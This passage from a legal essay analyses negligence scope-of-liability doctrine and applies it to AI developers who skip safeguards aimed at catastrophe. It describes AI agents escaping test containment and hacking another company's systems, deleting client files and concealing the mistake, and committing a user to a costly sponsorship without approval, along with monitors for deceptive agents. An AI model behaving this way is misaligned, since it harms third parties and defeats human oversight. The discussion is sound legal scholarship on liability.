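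Lawyers usually reconcile the cases by saying that the boy suffered an expected type of harm in an unexpected manner, whereas the factory worker suffered an unexpected type of harm. Yet both were burned, and the factory worker was burned by the same liquid that might have splashed him. The Court of Appeal reached its result only by including the way the accident happened in its description of the type of harm. Had the Lords done the same, they would have classified the boy's harm as injury by explosion and denied him damages.

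Richard Wright, who also rejects the Hand formula, thinks that courts apply a different limit, which Wright (2003), in *The Grounds and Extent of Legal Responsibility*, calls "risk playout". A defendant is liable if the harm occurred while one of the risks that made his conduct careless was playing out, before the resulting hazards had died away, even if the harm differs in type from the risk. Wright argues that the decided cases fit this limit better than the rule that drafters of successive *Restatements* have tried to establish. His limit fits the two British cases well. The risk that the lamps would start a fire within reach of a child did play out, whereas the risk of a splash in the factory had passed when the cover sank.

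Under Wright's limit, the plant workers would have a good claim if the risk that made the laboratory careless was that an agent would escape and do damage. That risk came about, and the fire followed directly from it. To defeat the claim, the laboratory would have to describe the risk more narrowly, as an escape leading to catastrophe. Wright's limit therefore replaces the difficulty of describing the harm with the difficulty of describing the risk.

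### How broadly to describe the harm

The drafters admit they have no rule for choosing a description. In their comments to section 29, they call for an "appropriate level of generality" and concede that in some cases the line will be "somewhat arbitrary". They leave those cases to the common sense of the jury.

*Hill v. Damm* was one of them. A man in his sixties had been sexually abusing a thirteen-year-old girl who lived across the street from him. Her mother had the school bus stop moved so she could watch her daughter get off near home. On the girl's first day back at school, she boarded her old bus, and the driver let her off at the old stop, close to the man's car dealership. He had hired someone to kill her, and she died. Her parents sued the bus company.

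The company argued that the risk it should have guarded against was further sexual abuse, and that a murder by a hired killer was a different type of harm. The trial judge agreed and ended the case before it reached the jury, relying on the gun illustration. The parents described the risk as physical harm to their daughter, which would include murder.

Doyle, writing for the Iowa Court of Appeals, ordered a new trial because a jury could reasonably have chosen either description. The evidence supported the parents' broader one. The mother had asked for a stop where she could see her daughter, the dispatcher knew there was some kind of danger, and the driver of the new bus had said over the radio that the man would kill the girl. But the court said the company would probably not have been liable if a stray dog had attacked the girl at the old stop, although a dog bite is physical harm too.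 So the court described the risk partly by its source, as contact with this particular man. The court also said the *Restatement* provisions seemed unclear.

The case shows how much a defendant's own knowledge can widen the range of risks that make its conduct careless. It is less helpful on how to treat a danger that was real but minor, because nobody suggested that the risk of murder was too small to justify stopping at the right corner, which would have cost the company almost nothing. The laboratory's precaution is expensive, so the size of each danger matters.

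Even so, the laboratory could lose solely because of how the jury describes the risk. If the jury describes it as "serious physical damage by an agent that has escaped its test", the fire is an ordinary instance of it and the workers recover, but the fire falls outside a risk described as "the death of a large part of the population". The word "risk" gives little guidance on which description to use. Stapleton, in *The Risk Architecture of the Restatement (Third) of Torts*, complains that the 2005 draft used it in the rules on duty, breach and scope of liability without explaining how those uses were related. Hurd and Moore, in *Negligence in the Air*, want to abandon this kind of analysis altogether.

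### Green and Gilead's answer to Porat

In *Maligned Misalignments*, Green and Gilead (2012) defend section 29 against Porat. Michael Green was one of the drafters of this part of the *Restatement*. He and Israel Gilead agree with Porat that a court should count every foreseeable risk when it decides whether the defendant was careless. Once a court has found breach, however, they would divide the foreseeable risks into reasonable and unreasonable ones and make the defendant pay only for harm that came from the unreasonable ones. They accept that this may be a misalignment in Porat's sense, but they think it gives defendants better incentives and produces fairer results.

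Scholars on both sides of this debate, including Porat, would let the court use the full $110 million of expected loss when it judges the laboratory's care. They disagree only about whether the workers can collect.

The answer depends on what makes a risk unreasonable. The simplest test is whether each danger alone would justify the precaution. Fire would not, because its risk is valued at $10 million and the precaution costs $40 million, so under this test the workers recover nothing.

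This simple test gives a strange result in Porat's stairway example, where the railings are worth their cost only if the court counts the risks to both groups of employees. The risk to each group would be reasonable by itself, so an employer whom the court had just found careless would owe nothing to anyone who fell. A sensible version of the rule must therefore cover risks that are unreasonable only in combination. It could treat a risk as unreasonable if the risk belongs to a set that justifies the precaution but would not justify it without that risk. Both groups of employees would then recover.

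The workers at the plant still lose under this improved test, because the danger of a catastrophe would justify containment even without the danger of fire. This result changes with the cost of containment, as the table shows. The last column gives Porat's rule.

| Yearly cost of containment | Fire must justify it alone | Fire must be needed in some justifying set | Fire need only be foreseeable |
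|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | Workers recover | Workers recover | Workers recover |
| $40 million | Nothing | Nothing | Workers recover |
| $105 million | Nothing | Workers recover | Workers recover |

The results in the middle column are awkward. The workers win when containment is cheap, lose when it costs $40 million, and win again when it costs $105 million, because at that price the court needs the danger of fire to justify containment. The fire and the injuries are the same each time, so it is hard to explain to an injured worker why a more expensive safeguard would have improved his claim. The simple test avoids this problem, but when containment costs $105 million it would also deny recovery to the victims of an actual catastrophe, since the $100 million expected loss from that risk would not justify containment by itself.

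Green and Gilead's argument about incentives depends on who bears the burden of a precaution. In later work they argue that taking a risk often benefits people other than the person who takes it. Both sides discuss a doctor deciding whether to deliver a large baby by caesarean section. Suppose the baby's size made the operation necessary, the doctor did not perform it, and the baby died because of an undetectable knot in the umbilical cord. A natural birth carries a slightly greater danger from knots, but that danger alone would never justify surgery. Porat and Cooter would make the doctor pay, but Green and Gilead would not, because mothers and babies enjoy most of the benefits of natural birth. A doctor who must pay for the ordinary risks of natural birth, and gains nothing from its advantages, will operate too often when the baby's size is borderline.

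This is a good argument about doctors, but a weaker one about the laboratory. The laboratory pays most of the $40 million from its own budget, so it already has a strong reason not to overspend on containment. Liability for fires would also change its decision only if it already expected to pay between $30 million and $40 million a year for catastrophes. If it expected to pay less, it would still skip containment, and if it expected to pay more, it would buy containment anyway.

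The case for limiting recovery in the running example rests mostly on fairness. Suppose a second laboratory's agents could start fires but could not cause a catastrophe. It also skips the $40 million safeguard, and a fire injures its neighbors. Skipping the safeguard was not careless in its case, so it pays nothing. Its neighbors faced the same danger of fire as the workers in the running example, and a defender of section 29 can ask why the workers should collect $100 million because of an additional danger that threatened mainly other people. The workers can answer that the defendant they are suing was careless, that the law required it to adopt the safeguard that would have prevented their injuries, and that if they lose, it keeps the $40 million while they bear the loss. Neither argument seems decisive.

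### Which protection the defendant owed the victim

*The Gun and the Paperweight* offers a way of classifying risks that avoids the strange results in the table. Fennell treats a precaution as a bundle of "risk control services", each of which guards against one danger, and asks which of these services was worth providing. In her example, an accountant named Duncan uses a loaded gun as a paperweight, and his client Petra knocks it off the desk, breaking two of her toes. Putting the gun away would have protected Petra from being shot and from a heavy object falling on her foot.

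Fennell borrows her method from how firms decide whether to keep making a product. An airline may sensibly run a weekend flight that does not earn its share of the cost of the plane, as long as it earns more than the extra cost of running it. A flight that earns less than that extra cost loses money, even if the airline as a whole is profitable. Fennell likewise sets aside the costs that a precaution's protections share, such as the effort of putting the gun in a drawer, and compares each protection's benefit with the costs that belong to it alone. A protection worth more than its own costs is a contributor, one worth less is an "eroder", and one that breaks even is a wash. The defendant pays for harm from a danger only if protection against it was a contributor.

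Petra loses on this test, as Kim does in the *Restatement*. People evidently think that protecting toes isn't worth giving up heavy paperweights, since nobody considers an ordinary paperweight careless. Fennell gives a clearer case, in which the keeper of a coal-fired lighthouse carelessly fails to light it. If a ship runs aground as a result, he must pay. But suppose the lighthouse's soot normally makes a nearby road less slippery, and a car skids because there is no soot that night. The keeper owes the driver nothing, because he had no duty to spread soot over the neighborhood.

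She partly agrees with Porat about the stairway. Suppose that railings cost $800 and protect 100 people. Half face a high risk of falling and gain $13 each, and the other half face a low risk and gain $5 each, for a total benefit of $900. Protecting more people adds nothing to the cost, so both groups help to justify the railings and anyone who falls should recover. Now suppose that railings also spread germs and block the view, at a cost of $6 a person, and that the high-risk group gains $25 each. The railings are still worth building, but they leave each low-risk person, who still gains only $5, $1 worse off. An employer who leaves them out is careless toward the high-risk group and owes nothing to a low-risk person who falls.

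For the laboratory, recovery depends on whether protection from ordinary accidents has any cost of its own. In the running example it has none, because one payment of $40 million removes both dangers. Protection from fire is a $10 million benefit at no extra cost, so it is a contributor and the workers recover, whether containment costs $5 million, $40 million or $105 million. The result would change if $12 million of the $40 million were the value of useful work that agents could otherwise do on the plant's machinery, and the catastrophe could be prevented without giving up that work. Protection from fire would then cost $12 million and save $10 million, so the workers would lose, although containment as a whole would still be well worth its cost.

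Courts will seldom have such figures, so Fennell suggests a clue. If a protection is a contributor, it should justify the precaution by itself once enough people are exposed to the danger. No law requires people to put away ordinary paperweights, however many clients visit, which suggests that protecting toes is an eroder. Protection against fires would pass this test. With five similar plants near the laboratory, the expected loss from fires would be about $50 million a year, enough to require containment without counting the catastrophic risk. But courts have no settled practice on containing AI agents to infer this from, so a judge would have to rely on estimates.

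She also proposes that courts start from the present rule and let the plaintiff show that the danger that injured him plausibly helped to justify the missing precaution. The defendant could then try to prove that protecting against that danger would have done more harm than good. The workers could easily make their showing, and the laboratory would have to identify some real benefit of leaving the plant exposed, apart from the money it saved.

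## The dispute over whether carelessness is relative to person and type of harm

Porat, Green and Gilead disagree about damages, but all of them would let a court count every foreseeable risk when it judges the laboratory's care. An older view gives the laboratory an argument against counting them all. On this view, a person is careless only toward particular people, and perhaps only with respect to a particular kind of harm, so the danger to the public should not count in a suit by the workers and the plant's owner.

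### The woman on the platform

The view became famous through *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad*, which New York's highest court decided in 1928. A railroad employee was helping a passenger with a package onto a moving train when the package fell. Fireworks inside it exploded, and the shock knocked over scales at the far end of the platform. They hit Helen Palsgraf, who sued the railroad and recovered nothing. Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that even if the employee had wronged the passenger, he had not wronged Palsgraf, because nobody could have foreseen danger to someone standing so far away.

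Hurd and Moore lay out Cardozo's reasoning. Negligence is a wrong, and a wrong violates somebody's right. In accident cases, Cardozo thought, that right is a right not to face unreasonable risk. Palsgraf faced no risk that the employee should have noticed, so he did not violate her right. Cardozo summed this up with a line from an English treatise: "Negligence in the air, so to speak, will not do." Judge William Andrews, dissenting, thought that everyone owes the whole world a duty not to threaten other people's safety unreasonably, so anyone hurt by a breach can complain that a duty owed to her was breached.

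In *Palsgraf*, Cardozo decided only that carelessness is relative to persons. He suggested in passing that it might also be relative to harms, so that someone who risks trivial damage to property might not have to pay for an unforeseeable bodily injury. The laboratory cannot argue, as the railroad could, that the victims were unforeseeable, because people at a neighboring plant are obvious potential victims of an escaped agent. It must therefore rely on Cardozo's suggestion and argue that it was not careless toward them with respect to fire.

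According to Hurd and Moore, the first *Restatement of Torts* (1934) made carelessness relative to both persons and types of harm, and the second (1965) made it relative only to persons. Section 29 of the third makes the type of harm relevant again, when the court decides the scope of liability. Whether carelessness is relative to persons often comes up as a question of duty, which judges decide. Zipursky, in *Foreseeability in Breach, Duty, and Proximate Cause* (2009), counted forty-seven states whose courts plainly give foreseeability a significant role in deciding whether a duty exists.

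### How later defenders differ

Ernest Weinrib, a legal theorist, is among the scholars who, in Zipursky's description, defend the limit by appealing to rights and their corresponding duties. They see a negligence suit as a way to right a wrong between two people. Taken strictly, this view excludes the risk of catastrophe, because a danger to strangers gives the workers no rights.

Zipursky argues that tort law lets people hold others responsible for wrongfully injuring them, and that careless conduct alone is not such a wrong. If the defendant was not careless in failing to guard against the injury that occurred, he did not wrongfully cause it, however careless he was in other ways. Zipursky offers this argument as the justification that section 29 lacks. The drafters admit in their notes that their rationale has a "mildly uncomfortable conclusory aspect", and he thinks that the goals of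 compensation, deterrence and equal concern for others all favor the broader foreseeability test. He acknowledges that his account probably cannot be combined with the most straightforward reading of the balancing test in section 3.

Coleman says in *Mistakes, Misunderstandings, and Misalignments* that the question is whether the injurer took the plaintiff's interests appropriately into account, not whether the conduct was too risky overall. In his example, a driver speeds a wounded person to the hospital, which adds 500 to the expected harm to pedestrians and subtracts 400 from the expected harm to his passenger. If the driver was careless and hits a pedestrian, Porat's alignment principle would make him pay one-fifth of the loss. Coleman would make him pay all of it, because his debt depends on what he did to the pedestrian and not on the good he did for someone else.

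Coleman does count one outside risk, the danger to a driver who endangers himself as well as others. He agrees with Porat that this danger matters, but he subtracts it from the cost of the precaution, so slowing down costs the driver 3 instead of 10. The driver is careless either way, but Coleman never treats the danger to him as part of the harm to the victim. Coleman replies to four of Porat's five kinds of misalignment, but he does not discuss the stairway without railings, the one closest to the laboratory's case.

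Gregory Keating, who reviewed this exchange for Jotwell in 2012, thought the dispute depended on what negligence rules are for. Porat treats them as rules of thumb for reaching efficient results, while Coleman treats them as parts of an institution with its own logic.

Of these writers, Geistfeld (2011), in *The Principle of Misalignment*, is the most open to counting a catastrophe. For him, duty determines which threatened harms enter the calculation, and the standard of reasonable care determines what the defendant must do about them. Courts define duty for whole classes of cases, so they can consider more than the danger to the plaintiff, but they cannot award damages for a harm that the duty does not cover.

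Geistfeld also denies that the law must give a harm the same value when judging care as when awarding damages. Most American wrongful death law pays nothing for the dead person's lost pleasures of life, yet the danger of death counts heavily in the standard of care. He reasons that money cannot repair a death, so the law puts prevention first. That reasoning seems to apply even more strongly to a catastrophe. But he adds that courts have left most purely economic and emotional losses out of the duty, and losses outside the duty do not count toward breach.

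### Hurd and Moore's attack

Hurd and Moore reject the whole approach, beginning with Cardozo's claim that people have rights against being put at risk. They argue that risk depends on what somebody knows, since a being who knew everything would see no risks, only harms that will or will not happen. A person whom a risk never harms has therefore lost nothing, and her right is that others not cause her harm. The railroad could owe Palsgraf personally a duty not to harm her, as Andrews thought. So even if every duty is owed to a particular person, the duty need not be limited to foreseeable dangers to that person.

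They then discuss which risks count toward a finding of carelessness. A barge owner deciding whether to keep an attendant aboard should consider the risk of the damage that actually occurred, as well as collisions, deaths, and the chance that a loose barge will wedge under a wharf and flood the neighbors. If all these risks count, they say, any harm that follows comes from one of the risks that made the owner careless, so a rule limiting recovery to such harms would exclude nothing.

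They also stress that the risk is hard to describe, a problem that divided the courts in *Hill v. Damm*. In their example, someone winds a neighbor's antique clock too tightly, and a passing driver, distracted by the sight through the window, crashes into the neighbor's car. The crash falls within the risk if the risk is described as damage to the neighbor's property, but not if it is described as damage to the clock.

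Their argument from fairness relies on *Petition of Kinsman Transit Co.*, a 1964 federal appeal. Ice knocked a badly moored ship loose, the ship dislodged another, and the two jammed a drawbridge and caused flooding for miles. Judge Henry Friendly reasoned that if the likely, lesser damage already made the defendant careless, the small chance of something worse should "inculpate him further rather than limit his liability". Hurd and Moore add that once the larger risk has justified a precaution, the defendant has no excuse left for running the smaller one. Fennell's test gives a similar result when a precaution cannot be divided.

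*Kinsman* fits the laboratory's case imperfectly. In *Kinsman*, the conduct was careless because of a probable small harm, but an improbable large one occurred, whereas at the plant the large harm made the conduct careless and the small one occurred. Friendly also required that the two harms be of the same general sort, arise from the same forces and threaten the same class of people. An escaped agent would be the source of both the fire and the catastrophe, but the laboratory would deny that they are the same sort of harm.

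The weakest step in the attack is the move from counting a risk to saying that it made the conduct careless. When a hunter hands a child a loaded gun, the danger to her toes can be counted, but the hunter would be careless even without that danger. Hurd and Moore's reply depends on cases in which no single risk is decisive.

### Three risks and one precaution

Suppose that a laboratory could spend $40 million a year on a safeguard that removes three dangers: a fire at a plant, the contamination of a town's water and a collision on a nearby railroad. Each has an expected loss of $15 million a year. Removing one danger, or even two, would not justify the cost, since two come to only $30 million. All three come to $45 million, so a court that adds them up finds a breach.

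A court that considers one plaintiff at a time compares a $40 million safeguard with $15 million of expected loss in every suit. It must conclude that the laboratory was careless toward nobody, although the laboratory saved $40 million by leaving its neighbors with $45 million of expected loss in total. The court also cannot identify one danger that made the laboratory careless, since removing any one of the dangers would make its decision reasonable.

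Hurd and Moore support this objection with the example of a mother driving a carpool at sixty-five miles an hour while she looks for a cassette tape. The added dangers to her passengers, other drivers, hitchhikers and animals on the road are each small, but together they outweigh the trouble of pulling over. If she runs into the car ahead, almost anyone would say she was driving carelessly, even if the danger of that collision alone would not have required her to stop.

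One solution is to let a plaintiff recover if the danger to him was either enough by itself to require the precaution or necessary to the finding of breach. This works if the safeguard costs $40 million but fails if it costs $25 million, because any two of the dangers would then justify it, so no single danger is enough or necessary. Hurd and Moore compare this to firing a slingshot full of stones into a crowd, where no particular person is likely to be hit but somebody probably will be.

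The better repair is the test in the middle column of the last section's table, under which a danger counts if it is a needed part of some set of dangers that would justify the precaution. Hurd and Moore adapt it from the philosopher John Mackie's account of causes. It gives the right answer at both prices. It excludes only a small danger that sits beside one large enough to justify the precaution alone, as the danger of fire does in the running example.

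Hurd and Moore argue that this last exclusion is indefensible. A laboratory might create $110 million of expected loss through eleven separate $10 million dangers, one of them a fire at the plant. Any five would justify $40 million of containment and any four would not, so each danger is a necessary part of some set that justifies the containment, and the workers recover. The laboratory in the running example creates the same total expected loss and the same danger of fire, but its workers get nothing because the other $100 million comes from a single catastrophe. They ask why a defendant should escape because he had "the good fortune to also create a very great risk".

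Warren Seavey, an early defender of the rule, thought that large risks displace small ones. On this view, the owner of a vicious dog is liable when it bites somebody but not when it clumsily knocks a person over. Hurd and Moore suspect that Seavey chose his description of the risk to get the result he wanted. He also does not explain why a large risk should displace a small one.

Defenders can also appeal to fairness. Driving carries many tiny dangers, such as bee stings, sonic booms and burst tires. Suppose that together they outweighed the benefits of a trip, and a seagull bounced off the car's roof and hit an old lady. It seems harsh to make the driver pay for her injury because he might have been stung by a bee. Hurd and Moore reply that if the dangers were knowable and together outweighed the benefits, he should not have been driving. Few drivers could weigh all those dangers, but they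 answer that people use one vivid danger, such as hitting the car in front, as a stand-in for the rest.

Zipursky's reply is the strongest. He says the critique assumes that carelessness means failing a test that adds up everybody's risks. If it means failing to take ordinary care not to injure this person, the jury need not compare $15 million with $40 million. It can ask whether a prudent laboratory would have left the plant exposed to fire, ask the same about the town's water and the railroad, and answer no each time. This avoids the paradox by giving up the numerical comparison. It works well for the mother with the cassettes, since jurors know how careful drivers behave, but they don't know how careful laboratories test AI agents.

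### What each view means for the workers

On the strictest relational view, the catastrophe counts only to the extent that it threatens the plaintiffs. At the earlier figure of $1,000 a year for each person the catastrophe would kill, a plant with 1,000 workers adds $1 million a year to the $10 million for fire. The $11 million total is far below $40 million, so there is no breach. A shopkeeper who lost $50,000 of equipment to the same agent would have an even weaker case, unless the court pooled the danger to him with the danger to others in his position. Cardozo's reference to risk "to another or to others within the range of apprehension" gives some support for pooling risks to different people, but not for pooling the risk of fire with the risk of catastrophe.

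Under Coleman's treatment of self-risk, the workers could win in a narrow set of cases, because a catastrophe would also hurt the laboratory. The laboratory's own expected loss is subtracted from the cost of containment. To bring that cost from $40 million to below $10 million, the expected loss must exceed $30 million a year. If the annual chance of catastrophe is 1 in 10,000, the laboratory must stand to lose more than $300 billion. The largest AI companies might have that much to lose, but a start-up would not. This would be an odd reason for an injured worker to win, and Coleman does not discuss such a case.

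Under Zipursky's account, the workers would have to persuade the jury that leaving the plant exposed to fire was careless. Expert testimony about catastrophe would do little to prove that, and a judge might exclude it. The workers could still win on the danger of fire alone, as they could under Wright's standard.

Under Geistfeld's approach, the court could count the catastrophe if the duty covers it, but perhaps not all of it. If more than $700 billion of the trillion-dollar loss were lost business rather than death, injury or damaged property, the rest would contribute less than $30 million a year. Even with the $10 million for fire, the total would be below the cost of containment, so the laboratory would not be in breach. If the court did find a breach, the workers would seem to have a good claim, since the duty covers foreseeable physical harm, including harm from fire. But Geistfeld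 quotes section 29 with approval, so the laboratory could still argue that fire was not among the risks that made it careless.

Hurd and Moore would count the full $110 million and reject that last argument. The laboratory would have to rely on the older doctrines of proximate cause, which can cut off liability when, for example, someone else's act comes between the carelessness and the harm. Those doctrines would not help it much if the agent went straight from the test network to the plant's controls.

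## When the skipped safeguard was aimed at catastrophe and the injury was ordinary

Doctrines about intervening acts matter more when someone commits a crime with the help of an AI system, because the developer can blame the criminal. Many courts once treated a deliberate crime as the end of the causal chain. Under the *Restatement (Third)*, a court applies the same test to the crime that section 29 applies to any harm, which is whether it came from one of the risks that made the defendant careless. A landlord who leaves an apartment building's front door lock broken is careless because a burglar might walk in, so the burglary does not excuse him. In *Hill v. Damm*, the Iowa court sent the parents' claim against the bus company to a jury even though a hired killer had committed the murder.

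A developer's liability for other people's crimes therefore depends heavily on how the court describes the risk. The table gives a narrow and a broad description of the risk for each of four safeguards that developers adopt partly or mainly to prevent catastrophe.

| Skipped safeguard | Ordinary injury | Narrow description of the risk | Broad description of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters against biological misuse | A user poisons one person | An epidemic or attack that kills thousands | Deliberate poisoning with the model's help |
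| Containment of agents under test | Another company pays to clean up its computers | Permanent loss of control over an agent | Damage by an agent that has escaped its test |
| Security for model weights | Criminals use a stolen copy for fraud | A hostile state builds weapons with the model | Crime committed with a stolen model |
| Monitoring for deceptive behavior | An agent deletes a customer's files | An agent secretly works against human control | Harm that an agent causes and conceals |

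None of the injuries fits the narrow description. The first three fit the broad one, and the deleted files fit it only if the agent hid what it was doing. The victims must also prove factual cause and a kind of loss that courts compensate, and those requirements may decide more cases than the description does.

### One person poisoned

A biological filter is a program that scans users' requests and the model's replies and blocks those that would help someone make a biological weapon. Suppose a developer weakens its filter to save money, and a user poisons a relative after getting advice from the model. If the poison was a garden plant or prescription pills, the victim has no claim based on the weakened filter, because even at full strength it would have let the user's questions through. The filter screens for viruses, bacteria and the few toxins that governments treat as weapons.

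The victim has a better case if the poison was ricin, a toxin that governments control as a possible weapon. A full-strength filter would probably have blocked the request. The developer would reply that the poisoner could have used a search engine instead, and the victim would have to persuade a jury that the poisoner would more likely have given up or failed. The chat logs should help, since they record what the poisoner knew before he asked.

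A victim who proves that much should usually win on scope of liability. The filter exists to stop users from deliberately poisoning people, so the user's crime is the risk that made weakening it careless. The developer can argue that it built the filter to save thousands of people, but that is mostly a point about the number of victims, and negligence law generally requires only the type of harm to be foreseeable, not its extent. Courts developed that rule for plaintiffs whose injuries were worse than anyone expected, such as a person whose thin skull makes a light blow deadly, but there is no obvious reason it should not also cover an injury smaller than the one the defendant feared. The developer could add that an epidemic spreads and a poisoning does not. That is a real difference in type, but it is hard to rely on when the filter also covered toxins that do not spread.

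### A stranger's clean-up bill

Suppose an agent under test escapes through a gap in its network and breaks into another company's computers, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face in July 2026. The hacked company in this example spends $2 million working out what the agent touched and rebuilding its systems. Proper containment would have prevented the escape, which establishes factual cause. The broad description of the risk also fits, because a developer that tests how well an agent can hack should know that an escape endangers other people's computers first.

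The developer has no human criminal to blame, but it might argue that nobody could have predicted what the agent would do. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, agrees that a developer cannot foresee the particular steps an agent will choose. Some scholars answer that courts can ask about the class of failure instead, since the class is foreseeable even if no single failure is. Yao accepts that this helps to establish a duty of care, but objects that it does not show how to divide fault among several parties. Here there is little fault to divide, because only one company ran the test. California's AB 316, which Yao also discusses, prevents a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing, as a standalone defense, that the system acted autonomously.

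The harder question is whether a court would class the bill as property damage or pure economic loss. The claim probably succeeds if the agent erased data or disabled machines, but it is doubtful if the agent only read files and the engineers found every computer intact. The railroad in *American Cyanamid* also sued over a clean-up, but in that case a chemical had spilled onto the ground.

### Fraud with a stolen model

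Model weights are the numbers a developer produces by training a model, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's filters. Imagine that thieves copy the weights from a poorly secured server and sell them. A buyer uses the model to imitate a young man's voice and tricks his grandmother into sending $60,000 by falsely claiming that he needs it to get out of jail.

She has the weakest claim of the four. She must trace the call to the stolen copy and show that the swindler would not have succeeded with a model that anyone can download. She must also name security measures that would have stopped these thieves. If they got in through a server that nobody had updated, a cheap fix would have kept them out. If a foreign intelligence service took the weights and later leaked them, only a very expensive security program would have helped, and the developer will say that such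 a program is meant to keep weapons away from a hostile state.

Two crimes, a theft and then a fraud, came between the poor security and her loss. The theft does not help the developer, because the security was meant to prevent theft. The fraud is a different crime by a different person, and it is within the risk only if the jury accepts something like the broad description. A jury might well do so, since fraud is an obvious use for a model that can imitate people. Even then, her claim would probably fail, even before a judge who shares Porat's view of scope, because her loss is purely economic.

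### A customer's deleted files

Developers can monitor agents for deception by having a second program read what an agent does and flag signs that it is hiding something. Suppose a developer skips this, and an agent working for an accounting firm deletes a folder of client records. If the agent misread an instruction and openly deleted the wrong folder, the monitor would have had nothing to flag, so the firm's suit fails on factual cause.

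If the agent botched its task and deleted the records to cover up the mistake, the monitor might have saved them if it could stop the agent in time, but an alert that reached an engineer an hour later would not have. A firm that can prove the monitor would have prevented the deletion has a good argument on scope of liability. Concealment is dangerous on a large scale because people cannot correct what they cannot see, and it harmed the firm in the same way on a small scale. No third party's crime breaks the chain of causation. But the firm is a customer and has probably accepted terms that cap what the developer owes, so a court may hold it to the contract. The firm may also have to argue that data counts as property.

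When an agent makes a mistake without hiding it, the accounting firm should name a precaution other than a monitor for deception. Yao retells a *New York Times* report about a man who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed on his behalf to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. The agent hid nothing, so a monitor for deception would not have helped him. Yao's crucial question is whether the agent ever asked the user to approve the sponsorship. A confirmation step before deleting four thousand files costs very little to build, and the accounting firm would much rather argue about that than about deception.

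### What the plaintiff gains from a cheaper precaution

The plaintiff's lawyer will look for a precaution that the ordinary danger alone justifies. In the clean-up bill example, suppose that escapes cause other companies $10 million a year in expected damage. The developer could have taken any of these three measures (the figures are invented).

| Measure | Cost per year | Share of ordinary escapes it stops | Ordinary loss it removes per year |
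|---|---|---|---|
| An alarm that sounds when an agent contacts an outside address | $3 million | 40% | $4 million |
| Blocking every outside connection except one that staff watch | $5 million | 70% | $7 million |
| A separate facility with no outside connection | $40 million | 100% | $10 million |

The developer was careless not to install the alarm, which would have saved more than it cost. But the alarm had only a 40 percent chance of stopping this escape, so the company cannot show that it would more likely than not have prevented the damage. Blocking the connections was also worth its cost, and it would probably have kept the agent in. The cricket fence argument does not help the developer here, because blocking the connections would have cost $2 million more than the alarm and saved $3 million more. The company can win on that omission without mentioning catastrophe, and section 29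 is no obstacle because damage to other companies is the only danger in the calculation.

The separate facility would certainly have worked, but $10 million of ordinary loss does not justify spending $40 million on it. A plaintiff who names the facility as the skipped safeguard must therefore prove the danger of a catastrophe to prove breach, and that proof supports the developer's argument about scope.

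A sensible plaintiff will name the expensive measure only if the cheaper ones would have failed. If the agent was skilled enough that blocking the connections would have stopped it only 30 percent of the time, the plaintiff can't prove factual cause by naming that measure and has to name the expensive one. This should happen more often as agents get better at escaping. Courts may therefore have to decide whether to count the unrealized catastrophe mostly when the suit involves one of the most capable systems, where the catastrophe is also the most plausible.

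### The precautions in the pending suits

Most people now suing AI companies over ordinary injuries can name precautions that would have imposed little burden. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide following months of conversations with ChatGPT. Their *First Amended Complaint* includes strict product liability and negligence claims over both the product's design and its lack of warnings. The Raines want OpenAI to verify users' ages, give parents control over minors' accounts and end conversations about methods of self-harm, the Los Angeles Times (2025) reported. They also allege that OpenAI already had technology that blocked requests for copyrighted material and chose not to apply it to self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. If so, the burden of applying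 it was small.

According to Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, the Raines allege that OpenAI's systems recognized injuries in photographs Adam uploaded, but that its moderation tool rated the last photograph at 0 percent for self-harm risk. A rule that ended conversations above a certain score would have missed that photograph, so the Raines have a better case on factual cause if they rely on the earlier warning signs. OpenAI replies that Adam misused ChatGPT in unforeseeable ways, that it directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he tried to get around its safeguards.

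A chatbot has so many users that ordinary harm might justify even an expensive safeguard. OpenAI's 2025 data show that 0.15 percent of users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent in any given week. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* repeats NPR's calculation that this is about 1.35 million people out of 900 million users. A safeguard costing $40 million a year would come to about $30 for each person in one week's count. A court could add up the dangers to these people as Posner did in *Davis*, because they are all the same type of harm as Adam's death. A company suing over an escaped test agent has no comparable group of potential victims to count.

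The murder-plot suit of November 2026 resembles the poisoning case and shows why a victim may have no use for a filter against biological weapons. James Gates, of North Carolina, alleges that ChatGPT fed his wife's fears about him and then helped her plan to poison him, and that he was violently ill for about 72 hours in July 2025. He says he found a note listing a toxic plant and various prescriptions. CBS News' *Man sues OpenAI, alleges ChatGPT aided wife in murder plot against him* reports that his nine claims include negligent design and failure to warn, and it mentions no claim about a larger danger. He also wants a court to order "meaningful safeguards", according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Man sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped wife plan to poison him*. Prosecutors charged his wife with attempted murder but dropped the case in April 2026, citing insufficient evidence.

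Gates may have trouble proving factual cause. Hindustan Times' *Wife used ChatGPT to try and poison husband* reports his allegation that his wife framed her questions as self-protection, telling ChatGPT that he might poison her. OpenAI could argue that even a well-designed safeguard would have taken her for a potential victim. Gates can answer that someone protecting herself would not need to know how to hide a poison, which he says was part of what ChatGPT told her.

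### Tumbler Ridge

The Tumbler Ridge suits concern a disaster that did happen. On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old in British Columbia killed eight people, six of them at a secondary school, and then herself. OpenAI's automated system had flagged her ChatGPT account for gun violence eight months earlier. Edelson PC (2026), the law firm that filed the first seven suits, says the families allege that a safety team found the threat credible and urged managers to tell the police. They also allege that managers closed the account instead, and that the company did nothing when she opened another.

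The precaution they stress most is calling the police. NPR's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026) reports that they also object to the design of GPT-4o, the model she used, which they say was built to "accept, reinforce, and elaborate" violent thoughts. One complaint, quoted in Mother Jones' *Victims Allege OpenAI Is Responsible for Mass Shooting* (2026), blames OpenAI's decision to let ChatGPT discuss violence with users at all.

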